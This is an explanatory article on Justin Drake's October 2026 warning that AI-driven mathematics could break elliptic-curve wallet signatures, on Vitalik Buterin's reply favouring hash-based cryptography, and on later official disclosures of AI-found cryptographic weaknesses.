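# Vitalik Buterin's response to Justin Drake's warning that AI may break cryptocurrency signatures

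## How wallets prove ownership and which assumptions they rest on

Cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether are digital money recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers keep identical copies of. No bank backs the accounts. Anyone who can produce a valid digital signature for an account can spend what it holds, and a blockchain generally offers no way to reverse a fraudulent payment. The money is therefore safe only if nobody but the owner can produce that signature, which depends on certain mathematical problems staying too hard to solve.

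In October 2026 two prominent figures in Ethereum, the blockchain on which ether circulates, argued publicly that AI might solve one of those problems. Justin Drake, a researcher at the non-profit Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, warned that mathematics done by AI might break wallet signatures before quantum computers do. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum and still shapes much of its technical direction, backed the concern and recommended a different kind of cryptography.

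### Keys and signatures

An ordinary Ethereum account begins with a private key, a secret random number d between 1 and roughly 2^256. The owner's wallet software picks d without registering it anywhere. The wallet then uses d to compute the matching public key, which lets anyone check the owner's authorisations.

The computation takes place on an elliptic curve called secp256k1: the set of points (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + 7 in arithmetic modulo a fixed prime close to 2^256. Bitcoin uses the same curve, as RareSkills' *Generate Ethereum Address from Private Key Python* notes. A rule for "adding" two points of the curve gives a third, and every wallet starts from the same published point G. The public key Q is the sum of d copies of G:

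Q = dG

Computing Q from d is fast. Repeated doubling gives 2G, 4G, 8G and so on, and combining these points reaches any multiple of G within a few hundred additions. But successive multiples of G are scattered over the curve in no visible order, so someone who sees only Q cannot tell whether a guess at d was close. Recovering d from Q is called the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem. For an ordinary computer, the best general method known takes about 2^128 steps, roughly the square root of the number of possible keys. A billion computers each taking a billion steps a second would need about ten trillion years.

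Cryptographers express this as 128 bits of concrete security, meaning the estimated work of the best known attack at the key size in use. Drake gives the same rough figure, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026). *Ethereum accounts*, part of the network's documentation, states more categorically that "you cannot derive a private key from public keys". Mathematicians can vouch only for the weaker claim that nobody has published a feasible way to do it.

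The signature scheme built on this curve is ECDSA, the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm. To sign a payment, the wallet first runs the transaction through a hash function, which turns any input into a short fixed-length output and which nobody knows how to reverse. Call the result z. The wallet then picks a new random number k, computes the point R = kG, takes R's x-coordinate as r, and calculates

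s = (z + rd) / k

in arithmetic modulo the number of points generated by G. The pair (r, s) is the signature. Anyone who has Q can compute (zG + rQ) / s, which comes out as R if the signer used the right private key. The private key goes into s, but the secret k masks it. If a thief alters the amount or the recipient, z changes and the old signature no longer fits.

### When the public key becomes readable

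People send ether to an address rather than a public key. The wallet makes the address by hashing the public key with the Keccak-256 function, keeping the last 20 bytes and putting "0x" in front.

When Alice opens an account, her wallet generates a private key d, computes the public key Q, hashes Q and displays the resulting address. Nothing is recorded on the blockchain yet. Bob then sends her 5 ether. His transaction identifies her only by her address, so the ledger links the 5 ether to 20 bytes of hash output, and nobody, including Bob, can tell what her public key is. Further deposits would not reveal it either. Alice's address is still fresh, meaning that its key has never signed anything.

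On Friday Alice pays Carol 1 ether. Her wallet signs the transaction and broadcasts it to the network, where it waits in a public queue, the mempool, until it enters a block. An Ethereum transaction has no field for the sender's public key, so the computers on the network calculate it from the signature by rearranging the checking equation into Q = (sR − zG) / r. A small extra value in the signature determines which of the possible points R was. The computers then hash Q to get Alice's address and debit her account. Anyone else listening can do the same calculation, so her public key is exposed from the moment of broadcast, shortly before the payment goes through, and the blockchain then keeps the signature permanently. The rest of her ether, a little under 4, is now in an account whose public key is exposed.

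Until Friday, even an attacker who could solve the discrete logarithm problem would have had no public key to work from. He would first have had to find one whose hash ends in Alice's 20 bytes, which would have taken about 2^160 tries.

Owners usually expose their public key when they first spend from an address. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a Google Quantum AI paper that Drake co-authored, notes that owners can also expose it by spending from the same key on a second blockchain or by giving it to a portfolio-tracking app. Signing a message exposes it too, even if the message never reaches the blockchain, because the public key can be computed from the signature alone. In Bitcoin, exposure also depends on the type of address. Addresses that begin with bc1q keep the public key behind a hash until the first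 spend, whereas the newer bc1p addresses publish it as soon as money arrives. By the paper's count, about 6.9 million bitcoin, roughly a third of the total, were behind exposed public keys in spring 2026. About 1.7 million of those were in an early format that never used a hash.

### A new machine or a new algorithm

An attacker could derive the private key from an exposed public key in two quite different ways, and people often conflate them in public discussion.

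A large quantum computer could break every signature scheme that relies on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, because Shor's algorithm, known since 1994, solves that problem efficiently on such a machine. Babbush and colleagues estimate that an attack on secp256k1 would take about 1,200 logical (error-corrected) qubits, built from fewer than half a million physical qubits. With half of the calculation prepared in advance, a fast machine could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. That is close to the roughly ten minutes Bitcoin takes to record a payment, but far too slow for Ethereum's twelve seconds. The speed hardly matters for an account whose public key has been exposed for years. Nobody has built such a machine. Existing hardware has a few thousand noisy physical qubits, according to *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum*, a page on the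 network's website.

The other way is a better algorithm for ordinary computers, which is what Drake warned about. Such an algorithm could go from unknown to usable in the time it takes to write and run a program, and anyone who learned it could rent the hardware. A large quantum computer, by contrast, takes years of industrial effort to build, much of it visible from outside, though the last stretch may happen in secret, as Babbush and colleagues expect. The damage from a classical algorithm would again depend on its speed. A method that took a week per key would threaten only exposed keys, while one that took a few seconds could also intercept payments waiting in the mempool.

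Post-quantum cryptography is designed to withstand attackers who have large quantum computers. A scheme that resists Shor's algorithm could still be broken by new mathematics, so a wallet could move to a post-quantum scheme and remain exposed to the danger Drake described.

No such break of a widely used system was public by late November 2026 (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). On 3 December, however, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery affecting algorithms "currently in use". Its technology chief would not say whether the threat involved quantum computers or name the affected algorithms, which may or may not include elliptic curves (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

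### Hardness assumptions

Wallet signatures rest on a hardness assumption, which is an unproven belief that nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem in a practical amount of time. For wallets, that problem is the discrete logarithm. Every practical public-key scheme rests on a similar unproven assumption.

No one has proved that private keys are hard to find, because a proof would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly find a solution whenever it can quickly check one. A candidate private key can be checked quickly by multiplying G by it and seeing whether the result is Q. If P equalled NP, there would therefore be a fast method for finding private keys, where "fast" means that running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. Proving that no such method exists would prove that P and NP differ. Researchers have tried to prove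 this since 1971, and *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes three theorems that rule out whole families of proof techniques.

AI has made progress on whether P ≠ NP but has not settled it. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) then put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave wallets relying on an assumption, because it would show only that some problems in NP are hard, and the discrete logarithm might not be one of them.

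Confidence in the curves therefore comes from experience, since many capable people have looked for a shortcut for decades and have not published one. That is real evidence, but it reflects the efforts of human mathematicians, and a well-regarded belief of this sort, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was refuted in October 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, the standard problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions. The hypothesis was that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that, and OpenAI also refuted it.

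No wallet depended on that hypothesis, and the new algorithms are of little use for solving actual puzzles. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (ETH here is the hypothesis, not the currency), Stefan Szeider worked out when OpenAI's algorithm stops being a plain exhaustive search. Even the better of its two versions tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number far larger than the roughly 2^265 atoms in the observable universe.

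The refutation concerned how the required work grows as inputs become arbitrarily large. A wallet key stays at 256 bits, so its owner depends on concrete security, meaning the amount of work an attack takes at that size. An attack can overturn the theory and leave every wallet safe. A better method with the same rate of growth could also reduce the work at 256 bits enough to put wallets at risk.

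### Curves, lattices and hashes

Three families of cryptography come up throughout the argument between Drake, Buterin and their critics.

| Family | What people use it for | Would a quantum computer break it? | Algebraic structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves | Signatures in Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets; merged signatures; compact proofs | Yes, with Shor's algorithm | A great deal |
| Lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) | ML-DSA signatures and ML-KEM key exchange, both US standards since 2024; computing on encrypted data | Designers chose them to resist one; no practical break of the standards is public | A great deal in the efficient versions |
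| Hash functions | Addresses; hash-based signatures such as the US standard SLH-DSA; some compact proofs | No; it would weaken them somewhat | Very little in conventional designs such as Keccak |

Adding two public keys on an elliptic curve gives the public key for the sum of their private keys. Designers use such regularities to build schemes that merge signatures or prove facts about hidden data, but attackers can use them too. Shor's algorithm works by exploiting a repeating pattern in this arithmetic. A conventional hash function scrambles its input so that, as far as anyone can tell, no useful relation between two inputs survives in the outputs. EconoTimes reports that Drake expects AI to make the most progress against the algebraic families of cryptography, in which he includes both curves and lattices.

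The only quantum attack on hashes is Grover's algorithm, which reduces a search of N tries to about the square root of N. Babbush and colleagues do not consider it a credible way to recover a public key from an address. Error correction would cancel most of the speedup, and the search is hard to divide efficiently among many machines.

### Where Ethereum uses elliptic curves

In a post on 26 February 2026, quoted by the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, Buterin listed the four parts of Ethereum that a quantum computer could break. All four rely on elliptic curves, so a strong enough advance in classical attacks on those curves would endanger them too.

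- ECDSA, on secp256k1, authorises transactions from ordinary accounts. Whoever breaks it can empty any account with an exposed public key.
- BLS signatures, on a curve called BLS12-381, carry the votes of validators, the participants who put up ether as a deposit and agree on each new block. Hundreds of thousands of them vote, and BLS lets the network merge many signatures into one. An attacker who could forge the votes of more than half could rewrite recent history.
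- KZG commitments deal with data from rollups, services that process transactions elsewhere and post the results to Ethereum. The commitment is a short value that ties the rollup to its data, so that a computer can check samples without downloading everything. A forger could pass off missing data as available.
- Some zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, use a third curve, BN254. Rollups and privacy tools rely on them, and a false proof could release money that nobody deposited.

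Using a fresh address helps only with the first of these. Validators' public keys are on record from the day they register, and the other two schemes don't involve a user's key that could be hidden.

Published accounts conflict on whether KZG's setup is safe against quantum computers. Before the scheme went into use, many participants jointly generated a secret number, published curve points computed from it and discarded their shares. *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* says one honest participant makes this setup safe, even against a quantum computer that tries to reverse it later. Babbush and colleagues say a single quantum computation on the published points would recover the secret, and from then on an ordinary computer could use it to forge proofs. Babbush and colleagues are right, because the published points still determine the secret, just as Q determines d, and only the hardness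 of the discrete logarithm keeps anyone from working it out. Deleting one share only stops the other participants from reconstructing the secret by pooling theirs.

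## What Drake warned and what Buterin answered

Drake posted his warning on X at 14:14 UTC on 7 October 2026, and Buterin replied at 23:28 the same day. These times come from X's post IDs, which encode when each post was published. Press reports disagree about the date of the reply because it appeared close to midnight UTC. *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026) dates it to 8 October, which is correct for London, Singapore and Auckland, but in New York it was still the evening of 7 October.

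### The mathematics behind the warning

On Tuesday 6 October, the day before the exchange, OpenAI published a large batch of mathematics by an unreleased internal model. FintecDaily's *OpenAI数学突破震惊币圈* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts covering 377 results in number theory, algebraic geometry and other fields. Some of the work concerned the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how prime numbers are distributed. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a human who had done it would get a Fields Medal immediately.

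In September another unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Neither that result nor most of the October results directly affected wallets. FAI, an American think tank, argues in *ai could end encryption as we know it* that the best-known open problems have little bearing on practical applications, and that the security of public-key encryption is the main exception. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*, the October release worried some of the world's leading cryptographers because further advances of the same kind might extend to the problems they rely on.

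The most detailed account of what Drake made of the release is in Korean, by 채 (2026), in *비트코인·이더리움 서명, 양자컴퓨터보다 AI가 먼저 뚫을 수도…드레이크 ‘벙커 모드’ 촉구*. OpenAI had reported no attack on the cryptography that blockchains use, and Drake did not suggest otherwise. He argued from the pattern. The previous few days, he wrote, had been humbling for human mathematical intuition, and he gave two examples of beliefs that had just fallen:

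- Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least about n log n steps.
- Deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero takes about n² steps (the 3SUM conjecture).

Drake also pointed to May, when AI unexpectedly disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He called the result a warning shot.

Multiplication and 3SUM support his argument better than Navier-Stokes does. In both cases, researchers believed that a task required a certain amount of work, mainly because nobody had found a faster method. Confidence in wallet security rests on the same kind of belief. But ordinary computers could already multiply numbers and search for triples quickly, so better methods only sped up tasks that were already feasible. To endanger a wallet, someone would have to make a task of about 2^128 steps feasible, which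 is a far larger reduction. The two examples are good evidence that experts can misjudge the minimum work a task requires, but weak evidence of how far off they might be about elliptic curves.

Drake had a further reason for singling out the curves. They have a rich structure, he wrote, which leaves room for sophisticated techniques, and he mentioned three:

- Schoof's algorithm, a fast way of counting the points on a curve
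- the Frobenius map, a symmetry that carries points of a curve to other points of it
- pairings, which combine two points into a single number in a simpler system

Cryptographers used pairings in the 1990s to break certain unusual curves (secp256k1 is not one of them) and later to build BLS signatures. Drake pointed out that designers of hash functions try to leave as little algebraic structure as possible to exploit.

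Drake stated his conclusion much more dramatically than his evidence. According to FintecDaily, he wrote that mathematical superintelligence had arrived and that centuries of mathematical progress might now happen in a few weeks. He asked whether something as small and convenient as a 64-byte ECDSA signature had been too good to be true, and suggested it may only ever have been secure because nobody had yet discovered how to break it. That is an accurate description of a hardness assumption, and it was just as accurate before OpenAI's release. The new part is Drake's estimate of how fast the search for a way to break it will now go.

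### Bunker mode

Drake hedged his claim. *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (Stone, 2026) quotes an English text in which he thought it reasonable to "brace for the possibility that ECDSA breaks before qday", the day a quantum computer becomes able to recover private keys. He added that the worst case was "months not years". He used "breaks" to mean recovering a private key in about a week on hardware that an attacker could actually get, such as a large cluster of graphics processors.

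The timeline of months is therefore a worst case, and Drake gave no probability for it. He did not claim that anyone had such an attack. His definition of a break is demanding. A discovery that cut the work from 2^128 steps to 2^110 would be major news among cryptographers but would fall well short of that definition.

The figure of a week per key also shapes the remedy. Since so slow an attack cannot intercept payments, a fresh address protects its owner until the first payment and during it, and only the money left behind afterwards is at risk. Drake's "bunker mode" follows from this. He called on the industry to start calmly planning a controlled, large-scale move of funds to fresh addresses:

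1. Holders move most of their money, with the largest and most expert going first.
2. Whenever they later sign a payment, they send the remaining balance to another fresh address. It can come from the same seed phrase, the list of words from which a wallet derives all its keys.

Drake stressed that this precaution requires no new cryptography and no new wallet. If the attack never comes, holders who make no mistakes will have lost little besides fees and effort.

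He repeatedly warned against haste for that last reason, writing that a hurried migration would do more harm than good. FintecDaily adds that the advice does not suit every wallet and address format. Bitcoin's bc1p addresses are an exception because they don't hide the public key.

Drake was mostly addressing companies when he asked large holders to set an example. He named five that could strengthen their cold storage, meaning funds whose private keys they keep offline: the exchanges Binance, Bitbank and Bitfinex, the trading platform Robinhood, and Tether, which issues a digital dollar. He recommended Project Eleven's "risq list" for finding Bitcoin addresses with exposed public keys.

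Drake offered small holders some reassurance. He expected an attacker to start with about 20,000 very early addresses, which he called "Satoshi's shield" because people generally attribute them to Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto. Each holds 50 bitcoin behind an exposed public key, for a total of about a million bitcoin. At a week per key, a single cluster would need nearly 400 years to work through them all.

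The shield is weaker than that figure suggests. An attacker who can pick any exposed key will start with the most valuable, and a single exchange wallet can hold more than a thousand times as much as one of Satoshi's addresses. Someone with half a bitcoin may well be far down the attacker's list, but an exchange can't count on the same. As 채 notes, the trade site Bitcoin.com News also cautioned that small wallets aren't guaranteed protection. The argument still fits Drake's view that the big custodians should move first.

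The first replies were mixed. Meltem Demirors, a partner at the investment firm Crucible, thanked him for a measured notice and asked what it implied for hardware wallets and multisig custody, in which a wallet releases funds only when a set number of key holders approve. The custody company BitGo answered that it had offered "bunker mode" since 2013. The cryptographer Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University shared Drake's concern, while Yehuda Lindell, who heads cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, saw no evidence that the mathematics of elliptic curves had weakened.

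### Buterin's reply

Buterin began with what people should not do. He did not recommend that anyone scramble to move funds to a new wallet that day.

Buterin then said that they should take the risk from AI-accelerated mathematics seriously and reduce their exposure to it where they could. For years, people planning blockchain upgrades had classified cryptography only by whether a quantum computer could break it. Buterin added a second category, cryptography that AI might weaken, which is not the same as the first.

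He next gave the examples of lattice-based cryptography in general and, within it, ML-DSA and fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which lets someone compute on data without decrypting it. ML-DSA is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers, which is presumably why Buterin called the situation unfortunate.

He then described what he took to be the common view, that elliptic curves will break while hashes and lattices are safe. He disagreed about lattices, and thought there was a good chance that the next two years of AI mathematics would seriously damage their concrete security.

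A scheme can lose some "concrete security" without collapsing, so Buterin's forecast covers a wide range of outcomes, some of which users would never notice. Suppose a lattice signature offers 128 bits of security and a new method reduces that to 100. The attacker's work would fall by a factor of about 270 million, which any cryptographer would take seriously, but a billion computers each taking a billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to break the signature. If the method reduced it to 80 bits, the same machines would need two weeks.

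His advice fits this reading. He wrote that people should choose hash-based schemes over lattice-based ones where practical, and set more conservative parameters where they do use lattices. Larger parameters give a scheme a wider security margin but make signatures bigger or computation slower, and they make sense only as a defence against partial progress. They would do very little against a method that solved lattice problems quickly at every size, so someone who expected such a method would advise avoiding lattices altogether.

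Buterin gave the risk to lattices as a major reason for Ethereum's "hash-only" direction. On Ethereum's post-quantum website, developers set out a plan to replace the validators' BLS signatures with a hash-based scheme called leanXMSS. A quantum computer would break BLS, so it needed replacing regardless of AI. Lattice signatures would also have dealt with the quantum threat, and the worry about AI explains why the developers chose hashes instead. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Backs Ethereum’s Hash-Based Quantum Security Plan*, from 19 October, reports that he supported the hash-based approach in a later discussion on X but did not rule out lattice-based solutions in the future.

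Buterin ended by advising holders to keep funds at an address that has never made a transaction, if doing so isn't difficult. But he wrote that he had lost more money through his own botched migrations than through all the hacks that had hit him. Those losses explain why he opened by telling everyone not to move their funds even though he shared Drake's concern, but they don't establish how often migrations go wrong in general.

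### Where the two men differ

The table compares their positions in October.

| Subject | Drake | Buterin | Buterin compared with Drake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI mathematics as a threat to cryptography | Could break wallet signatures before quantum computers do | A risk to take seriously and limit exposure to | Agrees |
| Hash functions | Have little structure to attack; can hide public keys now | The safer basis for new schemes, and for Ethereum itself | Agrees, and applies the point to design |
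| Lattices | Groups them with curves as algebraic, and so more open to AI | Good chance of serious damage to concrete security within two years | Goes further |
| Elliptic curves | Might break within months in the worst case | Gives no date | More cautious |
| Moving funds | A calm, planned migration, largest holders first | No scramble; an unused address is good practice if it is easy | More cautious |

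Drake and Buterin agree most about moving funds, despite the last row. Both told people not to hurry and favoured fresh addresses. But Drake wanted the industry to organise a migration, while Buterin considered using a fresh address a sensible habit for those who could easily do it.

Drake had already implied that AI might threaten lattices by putting them in the same algebraic family as curves. Buterin added a time span and a rough likelihood, and he drew a consequence for people who were about to adopt lattice schemes as the safe option. Drake's post was mainly about money in existing wallets, while Buterin's dealt at least as much with what developers should build next, where a mistake might take years to undo.

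Coverage of the exchange tended to blend the two positions. A picture caption in Ishtiaque's article describes Buterin as warning that AI could undermine both lattice and elliptic-curve cryptography sooner than expected. The only time span in his reply was two years, which he applied to the concrete security of lattices. He mentioned elliptic curves when summarizing what most people already believed, and that belief is chiefly about quantum computers. He did not dispute it, but he neither added a date of his own nor adopted Drake's. Anyone who cites Buterin as predicting that AI will break Ethereum wallets within months is attributing Drake's worst case to him, and anyone who cites him as predicting it within two years is misapplying the forecast for lattices.

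Buterin was more explicit in early December. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems*, he said that AI was unlikely to break existing algorithms completely, but that some systems might need longer keys and stronger settings, which would reduce performance. If he meant to include ECDSA, he has moved further from Drake, whose scenario of a private key recovered in a week would be a complete break. The two views are still compatible, because Drake was describing a worst case and Buterin was saying what he thought likely.

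## Whether elliptic curves are close to failing

Yehuda Lindell of Coinbase made the main objection to Drake's warning. Mathematicians have studied elliptic curves for decades without finding a general shortcut to private keys, and Lindell saw no evidence that anyone was close to one. That was a fair account of the public record in October. In early December the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use, but neither the government nor the companies named the algorithms. The evidence now consists of the published research and a few short statements from people who are unwilling to publish all they know.

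### Forty years of looking

Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed elliptic curves for cryptography in 1985. The best general attack on them uses a method John Pollard published in 1978, which later researchers have sped up by modest factors and spread over many machines. In 2009 a team in Lausanne used it to solve the discrete logarithm problem on a 112-bit curve. That took about 2^56 steps, or half a year on more than 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. A 256-bit curve would need 2^72 (nearly 5 × 10^21) times as many steps.

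In 1997 Victor Shoup proved that any method of breaking an elliptic curve that uses only the rule for adding points needs a number of steps close to the square root of the number of points. This limit applies to an AI no matter how intelligent it is. A faster method would have to exploit something particular about the curve or its coordinates, so it matters a great deal whether Drake is right that the curves have usable structure.

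Researchers have explored that structure, but their attacks in the 1990s broke only two special families of curves, which a quick calculation can identify. For ordinary curves of the kind that wallets use, nobody has published anything better than refinements of Pollard's method. Lindell's case is stronger than it would be if specialists had simply lacked ideas, because they tried several and learned where they stopped working.

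A shortcut would also let someone steal a lot of money. At the early December price of around $46,000, the roughly 6.9 million bitcoin behind exposed public keys are worth more than $300 billion, and nobody has visibly started stealing them. That is some evidence that criminals don't have a shortcut, though a careful thief might not be noticed. It is little evidence about intelligence agencies, which would have every reason to keep one secret. On 3 December somebody moved 50 bitcoin from each of four wallets untouched since 2009, Bitcoin's first year, to newer types of address, according to a CoinDesk report quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The obvious explanation is that the owner had read the news, but the blockchain records only that a signature was valid, so a thief with the right private key would have left the same record.

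### Drake's case, and his warning in December

Drake and Buterin can accept all of this and reply that it measures how hard the problem is for people. A fairly small group of specialists has worked on it part-time for four decades. If AI can do many years' worth of comparable work in a few months, the record is much less useful for predicting the next few months than it was for predicting the last few years.

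Drake's worry has a better precedent than the examples he gave in October, though it involves no AI. The discrete logarithm problem also arises in finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements, and some cryptographers had built pairing-based schemes on a particular type, fields of small characteristic. In 2013 Antoine Joux and several colleagues found much faster methods for those fields. By early 2014 Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel had calculated that one curve advertised at 128 bits of security had only 59. Researchers had studied the problem since the 1980s, but this loss of security took little more than a year.

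Those methods depended on features of small-characteristic fields, and nobody has carried them over to curves like secp256k1. The episode therefore supports both men, since it shows that a respected assumption can lose half its bits of security very quickly, and that the damage can be limited to systems with the structure the attack exploits.

EconoTimes, which had earlier put Drake's period of risk at 2027 to 2028, reported on 2 December that he had renewed his warning and now thought AI could expose non-quantum weaknesses in blockchain cryptography within months. He put RSA, the older public-key system that still protects much of the web, first among the major targets, followed by discrete logarithms in finite fields and on elliptic curves. That order is sensible because mathematicians have long known attacks on RSA that are far better than a square-root search, which is why RSA keys need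 2,048 bits or more while elliptic-curve keys need 256.

He also gave a scale for judging any loss of concrete security, starting from roughly 128 bits for current curves.

| Security remaining | Who could carry out the attack, in Drake's estimate | Reduction in work from 128 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | Nobody, including nation states | About 270 million times |
| 80 bits | Possibly a nation state | About 280 trillion times |
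| 60 bits | Anyone with a large cluster of graphics processors | About 300 billion billion times |

The bottom row roughly matches the break he described in October, which would recover a private key in about a week. If one graphics processor performs a billion curve additions a second, 2^60 additions would take about 1,900 processors a week.

The wallet curve has one more symmetry than a typical curve, and programmers use this symmetry to check signatures faster. EconoTimes mentions that this kind of shortcut may increase exposure. The symmetry is known to reduce security by less than one bit. Still, it is the sort of regularity Drake has in mind, and a designer worried only about security would probably have left it out.

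### From theorems to private keys

For AI to break wallet signatures, a practical shortcut has to exist and an AI has to find it. AI's success in mathematics is mostly evidence about the second condition. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a practical shortcut exists can't consistently put the chance of AI finding one above 5%, however good the models become.

The fall of the 3SUM conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis should change that 5%, but it is hard to say by how much. Outsiders can't estimate how often well-tested beliefs of this kind fail, because the published successes come without a list of the beliefs that the AI companies' models attacked without success.

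Cryptanalysis is in some ways an easier task for AI than proving theorems. A long proof needs careful checking, whereas anyone can try a proposed attack on a miniature curve and see at once whether it recovers the key. Models learn well from such clear, quick feedback. An attack also doesn't need a proof, because it is just as dangerous if nobody understands why it works. But results on miniature curves can mislead. A method may beat Pollard's at 40 bits and be much slower at 256, in which case years of encouraging feedback would not produce a working attack on full-size curves.

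AI's mathematical ability is therefore a reasonable basis for expecting it to help break codes in general, but weak evidence that it will break any particular scheme. The US National Security Agency and two other agencies endorsed the general inference on 2 December, when they wrote in a joint statement that AI's ability to solve previously unsolved mathematical problems has "real implications" for cryptographic systems. By then the agencies also had specific findings as evidence.

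### What officials and companies disclosed

The other signatories on 2 December were the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They wrote that American "SI" companies (the government's abbreviation for super intelligence) had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. In consultation with the companies, they assessed that these advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. They did not name an algorithm.

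The wording would fit a threat that is immediate for a few valuable targets, or one that becomes widespread in a year. In a separate advisory, the NSA more bluntly told the operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It wrote that the discoveries, together with the existing concern about quantum computers, presented "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two texts.

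They may address different dangers. Military secrets have to stay secret for decades, and the NSA pointed out that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, so an attack that is still years off matters today. A wallet owner faces a milder version of this problem. Anyone can copy an exposed public key now and attack it later, but they gain nothing if the owner has moved the money by then.

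The same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning "quite rare" in an interview for Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, went further than any official. He wrote that his company had received a briefing, that the matter was "a big deal", and that people should assume it concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves. No one else with inside knowledge has come as close to naming the curves publicly. But Prince was advising people what to assume, and a cautious person would give the same advice if only some of those systems were weak.

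Others thought the reaction was overblown. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, wrote that people were reading too much into the advisories and that the matter was a strategic priority, not an emergency. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too wanted businesses to move quickly to new algorithms.

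Nine Bitcoin developers issued their own statement on 3 December, saying they knew of no concrete attack and held no non-public information, according to Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*. Because they had not seen the findings, their statement is weak evidence that Bitcoin is safe. It is better evidence that the government and the companies had not briefed them, even though Bitcoin would need years to change its signatures.

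NIST, the agency that sets US civilian cryptography standards, also published a statement that day. It promised to release soon a faster timetable for retiring the standards that quantum computers threaten, again without naming an algorithm. NIST also said it was confident in the post-quantum standards, which, as Soghoian points out, seems to refer to Anthropic's published work on lattices, not the private disclosures.

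Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that the findings were theirs. In a joint statement, they wrote that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public.

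Two details matter more than the reassurance. First, if the weakness is in the mathematics, no software update can repair it, because every correct implementation of the scheme has it. Second, both companies have moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. Rebuilding that much infrastructure so quickly is expensive. The companies would be unlikely to do it if they had found only a theoretical curiosity, although the quantum threat already gave them a reason to replace their cryptography eventually.

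None of this establishes that secp256k1 is weak. The post-quantum standards replace RSA, finite-field systems and elliptic curves, and the companies have not said which of these they mean or how many bits of security have been lost. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms listed in the NSA's guidance that 256-bit curves are probably much weaker than people thought. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that the curve P-256 was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use that word differently from everyone else. They can apply it to any attack clearly faster than the design was meant to allow, even one that would take too much computation to carry out.

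These are an inference and a piece of hearsay, but if they were right, wallet owners would have good reason to worry. P-256 is the same size as the curve wallets use and belongs to the same general class.

### BN254 and BLS12-381

On 6 December, the Ethereum Foundation issued the first warning to name a curve that Ethereum uses. It advised people to treat BN254 as insecure and urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their funds over the coming weeks. Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the Foundation considered the curve vulnerable to today's computers but thought the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe.

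Tornado Cash is a privacy service that hides the link between the account that deposits money and the account that withdraws it. A user deposits a fixed sum into a shared pool along with the hash of a secret. Later, from a different account, the user submits a zero-knowledge proof that they know the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one. The pool's program checks the proof using the BN254 curve and pays out. Someone who could forge such a proof could withdraw other people's deposits, even if those people's own wallets were secure. Nobody can replace the program that controls the pools, so users can protect their deposits only by withdrawing them. Users had begun to do so by 7 December, according to EconoTimes' *Tornado Cash Users Move Ether After BN254 Security Warning* (2026).

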